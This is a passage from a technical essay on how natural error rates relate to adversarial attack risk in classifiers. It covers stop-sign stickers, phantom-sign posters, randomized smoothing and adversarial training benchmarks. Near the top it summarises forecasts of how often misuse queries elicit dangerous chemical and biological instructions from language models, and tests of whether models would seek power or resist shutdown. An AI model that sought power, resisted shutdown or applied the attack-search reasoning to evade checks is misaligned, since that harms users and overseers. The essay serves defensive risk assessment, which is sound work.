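where ψ is the score that only 1 query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can forecast the elicitation probability that only 1 query in 100,000 exceeds.

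The test queries tried to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage developers to release a model that will fail.

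The risk of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With one answer to each of n queries, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this risk from 1,000 queries with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. They also tested multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, given ordinary instructions such as to act as a business assistant. For these questions, their forecast of the highest elicitation probability was off by 0.05 on average.

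Their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, which is much smaller than real deployments. The forecasts also depend on which queries happen to be in the test, since only ten points determine the line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to make such forecasts of their highest risks more accurate.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

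The queries about dangerous substances were attempts at misuse, so a harmful answer to one would be an attacked error. The forecasts still worked fairly well because the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who rewrite a query after it is refused. Such attackers would change the distribution of queries, and a forecast made from the old distribution might no longer hold.

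The same is true of the stop signs. Stickers don't change the classifier's parameters, so I(x) in the formula for λ stays the same, but the attacker replaces Op(x) with a different distribution. If 1 sign in a million has stickers, a test of 30,000 random signs has about a 3% chance of including at least one, so the engineers could finish the test without an error even if stickers fooled the classifier every time. The attack also changes more of the sum than the shares Opᵢ, because Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs within a cell are uniformly distributed, whereas an attacker would search the cell for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

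Rare faults can therefore matter more in the attack branch of a tree than in the chance branch. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, apply similar reasoning to classifiers and advise testers to concentrate on adversarial examples that are likely to occur in operation. This is good advice for lowering the natural error rate, but an attacker who knows how to trigger a rare fault can do so at any time.

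Zhao therefore treats security as a separate argument that needs its own threat analysis. An engineer who copied the error rate of 1 in 10,000 from the fault leaf to the attack leaf would assume that attackers with stickers produce inputs in the same proportions as weather and traffic do.

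## What can be calculated about attacks from natural errors

Engineers can still learn something about attacks from the natural error rate. If a classifier misses 1 stop sign in 10,000, then some scenes fool it, and an attacker can look for one. Engineers can also use errors on images with added random noise to estimate how small an alteration would fool the classifier.

### Searching for a natural error

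Suppose an attacker has a copy of the classifier and a large collection of ordinary scenes with stop signs in them. The attacker runs the copy on one scene after another until it misses a sign. If the scenes come independently from the operational profile and the natural error rate is p, then N scenes include at least one miss with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1 in 10,000, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding a miss among 10,000 scenes and a 95% chance among 30,000. Engineers also needed 30,000 error-free draws to support a rate of 1 in 10,000. The numbers match because the attacker runs the same test as the engineers but wants to find a miss.

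This works only if the attacker has the classifier itself or can query it enough times, because a substitute trained on similar data may fail on different scenes. The scenes must resemble what the car's camera records. The attacker also has to recognise a miss, which is easy when every scene is known to contain a stop sign. They then have to restage the failing scene in front of a real car, which isn't possible for every scene. If attackers can restage only one failing scene in five, useful misses occur in 1 in 50,000 scenes, and the chance of finding one among 10,000 scenes falls from 63% to 18%.

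The attacker has to do this work only once, because a closely restaged scene should fool every car with that version of the classifier until the manufacturer retrains it.

The attacker can also choose inputs that are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. In the earlier example of partly covered signs, even a classifier without the named weakness missed 1% of them. Someone who covers signs at random in the same way and tests 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the classifier misses. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that a model that still makes errors on randomly corrupted images is not secure. If a language model invents 4% of the package names it recommends, 75 independent recommendations give a 95% chance of at least one invented name, but an attacker needs one that the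 model repeats.

Engineers would need an error rate below about 1 in 100 million to keep an attacker who tries a million scenes below a 1% chance of finding an error. They would need 300 million error-free draws to show that rate.

The formula gives only a minimum, because an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters doesn't have to search at random. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. By the 3/n rule, its error rate was probably below 1.5 in 10 million, so 10,000 random attempts would have had at most a 0.15% chance of finding an error.

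They then moved points along the sphere in whatever direction made the network's answer worse. Starting from points on the inner sphere, they found errors an average of only 0.18 away. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, even the closest two were 1.25 apart. The random test could have drawn any of the errors they found, so it missed them even though it sampled from the right inputs.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

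An error rate can also help predict how far such a search has to go. Engineers can make noisy copies of an image that the classifier reads correctly by adding an independent random number to each pixel value, where pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the random numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The share of such copies that the classifier gets wrong is called μ. Unlike the natural error rate, μ is specific to one image and one noise level, and engineers can estimate it from a few thousand copies.

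Suppose that the boundary between the right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the boundary lies at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting this equal to μ gives

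d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With σ = 0.1, typical noise has a length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away, which is about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.15 of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

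| Errors under noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate on noisy copies from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Increasing that distance to 1 would require an error rate below 1 in 10²³.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) showed that the boundary need not be flat. If it curves only slightly, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √n times as long as the shortest successful one, where n is the number of pixel values. For 150,528 values the factor is about 388, so a network can seem robust to noise even though a much smaller, well-chosen change would cause an error. An attacker who can choose the best change only within m random directions needs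 one √(n/m) times as long as the shortest, so control over 1% of the directions makes it only ten times as long. On three networks and three sets of images, the measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. An attacker using stickers also controls only part of the image, but the pixels under a sticker are not a random choice of directions, so the factor is only a rough guide for stickers. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the relation to other kinds of noise.

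Ford and colleagues tested the distance formula on networks for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For each test image they found the noise level at which the network was wrong 1% of the time, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The largest deviations came from a network with adversarial training, whose errors were further away than predicted. One network for handwritten digits did not fit the formula at all, because training against attacks had made it more robust to small changes without improving its performance in noise.

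The formula is less reliable for a single image. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189. When Ford and colleagues allowed any wrong class, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for poodles. The nearest error may be closer still, since an attack can miss it.

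A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to a boundary of any shape, but it bounds the distance to an error from noisy copies of the photograph instead of from the clean one. For any classifier with an error rate of μ under the noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the most robust arrangement possible at a given μ, and Ford and colleagues found that real networks were already close to it. The clean photograph could in principle be far from any error even though at least half of its noisy copies are close to one.

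To calculate an attack success rate from the distances to the decision boundary, engineers also need a limit on how much the attacker can change an input. Suppose they calculate the distance for 1,000 images, and 700 of the distances are shorter than the largest change an attacker could make. An attacker with full access to the model should then succeed on about 70% of images, if the boundaries are nearly flat.

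### A guaranteed distance

Engineers can also use errors under noise to guarantee that no small change will alter a classifier's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier that runs the original network on many noisy copies of each image and returns the most frequent answer.

Suppose that at least a share q of the noisy copies, more than half, come out as "stop sign". An attacker who changes the image by an amount of length r shifts all the noisy copies with it. Of all the networks with the same q, the one that loses most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its share of "stop sign" answers falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ). The smoothed classifier keeps its answer as long as this share stays above one half, which is true for every change shorter than

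R = σΦ⁻¹(q)

With σ = 0.5 and 99% agreement, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. At worst, a change of length 0.5 could reduce the share of votes to 91%, and a change of length 1 could reduce it to 63%. Replacing q with 1 − μ turns the formula for R into the distance formula above. For an ordinary network, that formula gives an estimate that depends on a flat boundary, but for the smoothed classifier it gives a guaranteed minimum distance, whatever network it uses.

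The engineers don't know q exactly, so they estimate a lower limit from a sample. To show with 99.9% confidence that q is at least 99%, they need about 690 noisy copies that all agree. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Classifying a photograph without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause an abstention with a change slightly shorter than R that brings the vote near a tie. A car that treats an abstention as "no stop sign" would run the sign even though the certificate was valid.

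Certificates put an upper limit on the attack success rate, whereas the search for natural errors puts a lower limit on what an attacker can find. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier was correct with a certified radius of at least 1 on 37% of the images. An attacker who can make only smaller changes could therefore raise its error rate from 43% to at most 63%. This limit applies only if the attacker cannot choose the image, because one who can will pick an image without a certificate. More noise allows larger certified radii but also causes more natural errors. Without an attack, the version certified for changes of length 3 got 56% of the images wrong, and the version certified for changes of length 0.5 got 33% wrong. In a fault tree with split branches, smoothing can therefore lower the probability of the attacked miss and raise that of the natural miss.

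Stickers change an image far more than the guarantee covers. A change of length 1 can alter a thousand pixel values by 8 steps each on the 0-to-255 scale. If stickers alter 5,000 values by 100 steps each, the change has a length of about 28, which is 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that a better analysis of the same votes would not help, because any change longer than R would alter the smoothed answer of some network with those vote shares. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

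*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of the method that other researchers have developed for rotations, shifts, tampered training data and changes to a few pixels. An engineer would have to choose the version that matches the attack, but a printed pattern seen from a moving car combines several of these changes.

The main obstacle in 2026 is still the amount of computation. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. The paper also argues that certificates are unsuitable where security is critical because they are wrong up to 0.1% of the time. In the stop-sign example, 0.1% is ten times the natural error rate. This problem is easier to fix than the amount of computation, because when all the noisy copies agree, doubling their number from about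 690 to 1,375 cuts the allowed chance of a false certificate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how fast the network's output can change with its input, and scales this to networks with billions of parameters.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) keeps smoothing but replaces much of the sampling with a formula, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a test on software that detects network intrusions. In every case, the smoothed classifier resisted attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the test counted only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. An engineer who put certified figures in the attack leaf would therefore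 probably overestimate how often attacks within the radius succeed.

### Spaces where almost every input is near an error

The distance formula and the certificates both need a separate test with noise. For some kinds of data, the natural error rate alone is enough to show that attacks exist. Gilmer and colleagues proved this for their spheres. If any model, however it works, gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

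−Φ⁻¹(μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of 1 in a million gives 0.21. The network that made no errors on 20 million points had an average distance of 0.18, which is below the limit of 0.23 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million.

On a high-dimensional sphere, even errors that cover only 1% of the surface come close to most other points, because most of the surface lies near the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Errors are farthest from the other points when they all lie in a single cap around one pole, and even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

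*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalized the result to any space with concentration of measure, which means that every set with at least half the probability is close to most of the space. In such a space, a classifier with an error rate of 1 in 100 has errors close to most inputs. If an input consists of n independent parts, an attacker can typically cause an error by changing a number of parts proportional to √n, a fraction of the input that shrinks as n grows. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find such errors in a reasonable time for inputs of this kind.

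Engineers would have to know whether photographs form such a space to apply these results to stop signs. Let h(α, ε) be the smallest share of inputs that can lie within distance ε of a set with probability α. If a classifier has a natural error rate of α, at least a share h(α, ε) of all inputs lie within ε of an error. In a strongly concentrated space, h is close to 1 even for small α and ε. In a space without concentration, h can be barely larger than α, and the natural error rate then implies almost nothing about attacks.

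Gilmer and colleagues raised this doubt themselves. They constructed a set containing 1% of images of handwritten digits, and the average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3, so the network's errors were much closer than the geometry of the data required.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gave a general method for estimating h from a sample of images, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) improved its accuracy. In both papers, an attacker could change every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps out of 255. With a natural error rate of about 5%, the first method found a set of errors within reach of 18.1% of the images, and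 the second found one within reach of only 6.3%. A classifier could therefore make errors on 5% of images and be open to attack on hardly any others. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration does not explain why existing networks are so vulnerable, but leave open whether any training method could produce such a classifier.

The set they found may also be unrealistic. It contains the images on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of what they show, whereas a trained classifier makes its errors on particular kinds of image. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such estimates misstate how robust a classifier could be because they ignore the labels. The true minimum for realistic classifiers may be well above 6.3%, but no one can calculate it from the natural error rate alone.

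In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data of at least one class occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and that one does exist if the regions of the different classes are also far enough apart. They call such data "concentrated", which is nearly the opposite of the earlier meaning. Photographs probably satisfy the first condition, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise. But this proof also gives no general way to train a robust classifier.

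### Exponential misalignment

If robust classifiers are possible, the vulnerability of real networks must come from the way they divide up the space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then estimated the number of dimensions over which the samples spread:

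(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. The result is 1 if the samples all lie on a line, and equals the number of dimensions if they vary equally in every direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions, while the real photographs of a class spread over about 10. For a network trained on ImageNet, the result was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Most of the samples that the CIFAR-10 network confidently classified as cats or trucks looked like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

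They argue that the mismatch also explains attacks. If the region that a network calls "cat" extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is probably close to it. They made this precise for a simplified region shaped like an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point to the region includes the term

(D − d) / 6

so every dimension that the region lacks adds one sixth. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance was about 500 for regions with few dimensions and about 50 for regions with all of them. In 18 real networks, those with lower-dimensional regions also resisted attacks better. Even the most robust networks had regions with about 250 dimensions, still far more than photographs have.

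This evidence doesn't establish that the extra dimensions cause the vulnerability. The samples start as random noise, so if a network's regions lie close to every point, the search stops early and the samples keep nearly all the spread of the noise. The nearby errors would then make the estimated dimension high, so the method itself would partly produce the link between dimension and distance. A region can also extend in every direction and still have a small volume. A network can't be more than 90% confident in two classes at once, so the regions of different classes can't overlap and can't each fill most of the space.

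The results help explain why the natural error rate gives so little information about attacks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network got 5.2% of the test photographs wrong without an attack and all of them wrong under attack. Test photographs vary in only a few directions, so they leave the network's behaviour untested in thousands of others, which an attacker can also use. Stickers on a real sign use fewer of these directions than a change to every pixel, but they can still produce images that a camera would almost never record in ordinary traffic.

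## Experiments that try chance and attack on the same model

Engineers need to know whether a classifier with fewer natural errors is also harder to attack when they choose between two, and how retraining a classifier to resist attacks affects its natural errors. Researchers cannot answer either question for real networks from theory, so they have tested the same models against both chance errors and attacks, on digital images, on road signs and in faulty memory.

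### Random noise and worst-case changes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind in *PRBench*. They trained 229 image classifiers on seven datasets, using thirteen training methods. To measure the effect of chance, they took the test images that a network classified correctly, changed every pixel value by a random amount up to a limit, and estimated how often the network was still correct, which they call probabilistic robustness. Subtracting it from 1 gives an error rate under noise, like μ in the previous section but averaged over many images. To measure the effect of attacks, they ran four programs that search for the most damaging small change to each image and counted how many images the network still classified correctly.

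The table gives some of their results for one network design on CIFAR-10. Noise up to 0.03 changes each pixel value by at most about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Right on ordinary images | Stays right under noise up to 0.03 | Stays right under noise up to 0.12 | Right under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
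| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial, adapted to random noise | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |

For 90% of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly, the milder noise had at most a 1% chance of changing the answer, but the strongest attack made the network misclassify every image.

Training with random noise made the network more reliable under noise but left it defenceless against strong attacks. Adversarial training helped against both, and this pattern held for most datasets and network designs tested. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe robustness to noise as a by-product of adversarial training, and suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed only at noise.

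An engineer who needs a natural error rate cannot take it directly from the noise columns, because they count only images that the network got right without noise, whereas the attack column counts all images. Multiplying each noise score by the network's accuracy without noise gives the share of all images it gets right under noise, assuming that images misread without noise stay misread with it. Under the milder noise, the ordinary network gets about 93% of all images right and the adversarially trained one 84%. Under the stronger noise the order reverses, with 45% against 80%. The better choice therefore depends on how noisy the camera's images are, although the noise scores alone would have favoured the adversarially trained network in both cases.

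In the stop-sign tree, such a trade can easily make the vehicle less safe. Adversarial training roughly tripled the errors on ordinary images, from 5% to 16%, and roughly halved the errors under the strongest attack. If it had the same effect on the stop-sign classifier, the natural error rate would rise from 1 to 3 in 10,000 and the attack success rate would fall from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4. The vehicle would then run fewer signs than before only if people had tampered with more than about 1 sign in 1,250. At the tampering rate of 1 in 1,000,000 assumed in the example, retraining would nearly triple the probability of the top event.

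The same experiments show why a measured attack success rate is a minimum. One training method concentrates on the worst of several random changes to each image. The resulting network got 42% of the images right against the first attack, 33% against a longer run of the same attack, and none against a different attack. An engineer who had stopped after the first test would have written 58% in the attack leaf when the correct figure was 100%. Engineers also have to run these tests on images that weren't used in training, because under attack the network in the third row did 25 percentage points better on its training images than on new ones.

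### Gains under noise with losses under attack

Adversarial training does not always improve both rates together. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents a version meant to lower the chance of failure under random changes. It gives less weight to training examples that fool the network very badly, on the grounds that these make the network use its capacity on the worst case. The paper compares this version with six established methods and a simple one-step attack on two network designs, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

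In all four combinations, the new method gave the best results at every noise level but, leaving aside networks trained only on the one-step attack, the worst results under both attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under the strongest noise rose from 77.0% with standard adversarial training to 80.6%. The share of all test images classified correctly under the more effective attack fell from 44.9% to 30.5%. In a fault tree with split branches, this retraining would slightly lower the probability at the fault leaf and raise the probability at the attack leaf from 55% to about 70%.

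Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir explain the loss by the weights, but their own results point elsewhere. An example with loss f, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, gets a weight proportional to

exp(−βf)

With β at 0.001, the value they suggest, an example with a loss of 10 weighs only 1% less than one with a loss of 0. Without the weights, accuracy under attack was 30.3%, almost the same as with them. Most of the change must come from how they generated the training examples, spreading them around each image instead of always seeking the worst one.

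The result was even more lopsided after training on the one-step attack, which raised the share of images that survived moderate noise from 50% to 89%, but the network still got fewer than 1 in 1,000 images right under the stronger attacks. A team that tested this network only on noise would conclude that the training had worked.

### Ranking models by one rate and by the other

These results can help test whether engineers could compare models by their natural errors instead of their errors under attack. Seven of the CIFAR-10 networks in *PRBench* had some form of adversarial training. Their rankings under the stronger noise and under the strongest attack have a correlation of about −0.7, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The network that did best under noise did worst under attack. The seven networks' scores are close, ranging from 93% to 95% under noise and from 44% to 49%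 under attack, so another round of training could reorder them. Adding the three networks without adversarial training changes the correlation to about 0.4, because those three did worst on both tests. Noise tests can therefore reveal that a network has had no adversarial training, but they are a poor guide to which adversarially trained network would be hardest to fool.

Another experiment changed the natural error rate but not the vulnerability to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports tests of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, on fifteen *common corruptions*, which are simulated effects such as blur, fog and camera noise. The researchers compressed the networks' internal representations into fewer and fewer dimensions. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and accuracy on clean images fell with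 it. Accuracy under attack was low throughout, even for the network with the most dimensions. Someone who saw only the corruption results might have expected that network to resist attacks best.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) extends the comparison to many kinds of benchmark, including tests of how closely a model's responses match human ones. Some benchmark scores correlated strongly with accuracy under attack and others hardly at all. The correlation often changed as the attack became stronger, and scores for human-like behaviour were often negatively correlated with accuracy under medium and strong attacks. A benchmark that predicts resistance to weak attacks may therefore mislead an engineer who expects strong ones.

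For language models that also accept images, the evidence is more favourable to a common ranking. These models use a vision encoder, a network that converts images into a form the language model can process. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of several encoders on captioning images and answering questions about them, with each type of corruption at five levels of severity. Two encoders lost less performance than other encoders built to resist attacks, for every type and level of corruption. One of the two was also in both of the most attack-resistant pairs of encoders. However, both had undergone very large-scale adversarial training, so the scale of training could explain the good results on both tests. The comparison also does not show how an ordinary encoder ranks against them.

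### Worn signs and crafted damage

Random pixel noise is only a rough model of what goes wrong on a road. Road signs fade, rust and crack, and someone could produce similar damage on purpose. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared natural and deliberate damage in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*. They trained an image generator on 4,529 photographs of damaged and undamaged signs, then used it to find realistic-looking damage that made a classifier fail. Thirty-two people rated the realism of the images from 1 to 5. Real signs averaged 4.17, the crafted damage 3.66, and simulated laser beams and shadows about 2.

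A classifier trained in the ordinary way correctly identified 90.1% of real signs damaged by natural wear. The two ordinary classifiers that Irshad and colleagues tested on deliberately crafted damage correctly identified only 4.6% and 1.3% of the signs, compared with 96.5% and 99.6% of undamaged signs. The comparison between natural and crafted damage is not exact because the two were on different test images, and Irshad and colleagues do not identify the classifier used on the real damaged signs.

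Training with crafted damage on half of the images reduced both kinds of error. The classifier now read 95.4% of the real damaged signs correctly, which halved its errors on them. Training on general corruptions such as blur and noise had reached only 93.4%. Accuracy on crafted damage rose to 50.7% for one classifier and 36.4% for the other, and neither did worse on undamaged signs. This is better than adversarial training did on CIFAR-10, perhaps because crafted damage, unlike tiny changes to every pixel, resembles what the classifier will meet in use. The result is the best evidence here for drawing a shared weakness in the tree. Both weather and an attacker could cause errors because the classifier handled damaged signs badly, and one repair reduced both risks. After the repair, attacks still succeeded about half the time or more, while the error rate on naturally damaged signs was under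 5%.

Irshad and colleagues also tested eight network designs on two sets of signs, which gives another check on whether the networks with the most natural errors are also the easiest to attack. On the smaller set, one network misread 1 of 309 undamaged signs and 308 of the 309 after the attack damaged them. Another misread none of the undamaged signs and about 95% of the damaged ones, and a third misread 13% and 94%. The rank correlation between the natural error rate and the attack success rate was about −0.3 on this set and 0.2 on the other, so ranking the networks by one rate did not help predict their ranking by the other.

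The ranking also depended on the attack. Simulated shadows fooled one transformer on 61% of signs and another on 94%. With simulated reflections, the first failed on 84% and the second on 71%. An engineer who gives an attack leaf a single success rate has to name the attack. If the attacker can choose either attack, the relevant figure is the worse result for each network, 84% for the first and 94% for the second.

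All of these tests were digital and used a few hundred images. Irshad and colleagues also printed some of the damaged signs and photographed them indoors and outdoors, and the classifier still misread them. The researchers did no tests on a vehicle.

### From stickers in the laboratory to cars on the road

In the best-known physical experiment, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misread the sign in every photograph they took in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames they recorded from a moving car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, which used altered speed-limit signs.

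Classifiers have since become much better at reading ordinary signs, but have improved less at reading signs with stickers. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained four network designs on a standard set of German signs. The networks read 96.0% to 99.5% of the ordinary images correctly, but only 50.4% to 66.9% of the images with the 2018 type of sticker pattern.

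They then used written descriptions of each sign to guide the training, because they had noticed that vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, coped well with attacks they had never seen. They wanted to pass some of this robustness on to small networks that can run in a car. All four networks then got about 99.99% of the ordinary images right, a natural error rate of 1 in 10,000, as in the stop-sign example, but they still got 31% to 45% of the images with stickers wrong. The weakest network's natural error rate had fallen from 4.0% to 0.01%, a factor of about 400, while its error rate on stickered signs had fallen only from 49.6% to 45.2%. The same classifier can thus have a very low natural error rate and an attack success rate close to one half.

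The sticker patterns were designed to fool a different network, so an attacker with access to the tested networks would probably fool them more often. Some of the nine other defences in the comparison also moved the two rates in opposite directions. Compressing images before one network processed them made it 1.8 percentage points worse on ordinary signs and 8.7 points better on stickered ones. The same compression made a network of another design worse on both.

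In the tests on commercial cars described in the first section, Wang and colleagues found that only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle worked (6.67%), although those two worked every time. They drove past each set-up only three times, at 5 miles an hour. By the rule for error-free tests, a combination that failed all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The 28 failed combinations together are stronger evidence. If all 28 had the same chance of success, their 84 failed runs would put that chance below about 4%.

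As noted in the first section, a likely reason for the low rate is that the cars remember signs, and a rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose stickers hide the sign in 84.8% of frames, the rate at which they fooled the classifier of Eykholt and colleagues. If a car had ten independent chances to detect the sign, the stickers would hide it throughout the approach with probability 0.848¹⁰, or about 19%. With thirty chances, the probability falls to 0.7%. Real frames aren't independent, since stickers that work at one distance usually still work a moment later, so the true figure lies between 0.7% and 84.8%. An engineer who used a per-frame success rate in a leaf that counts encounters could therefore greatly overstate the risk. This memory also protects the car against natural errors that last only a few frames.

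Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one successful frame may be enough. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests printed posters that detectors mistake for traffic signs. Of 121 participants, 21% thought a poster showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Outdoors, a standard detector identified the poster as a stop sign in 85% of frames on a sunny day and 48% at night. If frames were independent, ten frames at the 48% rate would produce at least one false detection more than 99% of the time.

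The researchers then drove two commercial cars past posters that imitated a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign, ten times in each scenario. They moved the car away after each run to clear its memory. The sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the runs. In a simulated driving system, a poster made the vehicle stop in all ten trials. Three earlier kinds of fake sign never made it stop, because the detector recognised them too late or not at all.

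These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, most of whose failures were attempts to hide a sign, but they show how quickly a low measured rate can become outdated. The 6.67% describes the attacks published by then, on the cars tested, and a newer attack with a different aim succeeded almost every time on cars of the same general kind. However, the posters in the newer tests were new to the cars, and the tests took place on a sunny afternoon with at most two signs.

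A phantom sign cannot make the vehicle run a stop sign, so it belongs in a separate tree, whose top event might be an unnecessary emergency stop. Lengthening the car's memory for signs would lower the value of the attack leaf in the stop-sign tree and raise it in the other. The defences against the posters had a similar problem. One cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs, which would raise the natural error rate in the stop-sign tree from 1 in 10,000 to 96%.

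### Flipped memory bits

In the experiments with images, the natural and the attacked inputs always differed in some way. Memory faults allow a cleaner comparison because chance and attack can produce the same fault. A network's parameters are stored as bits, and radiation, electrical noise or an attacker can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back.

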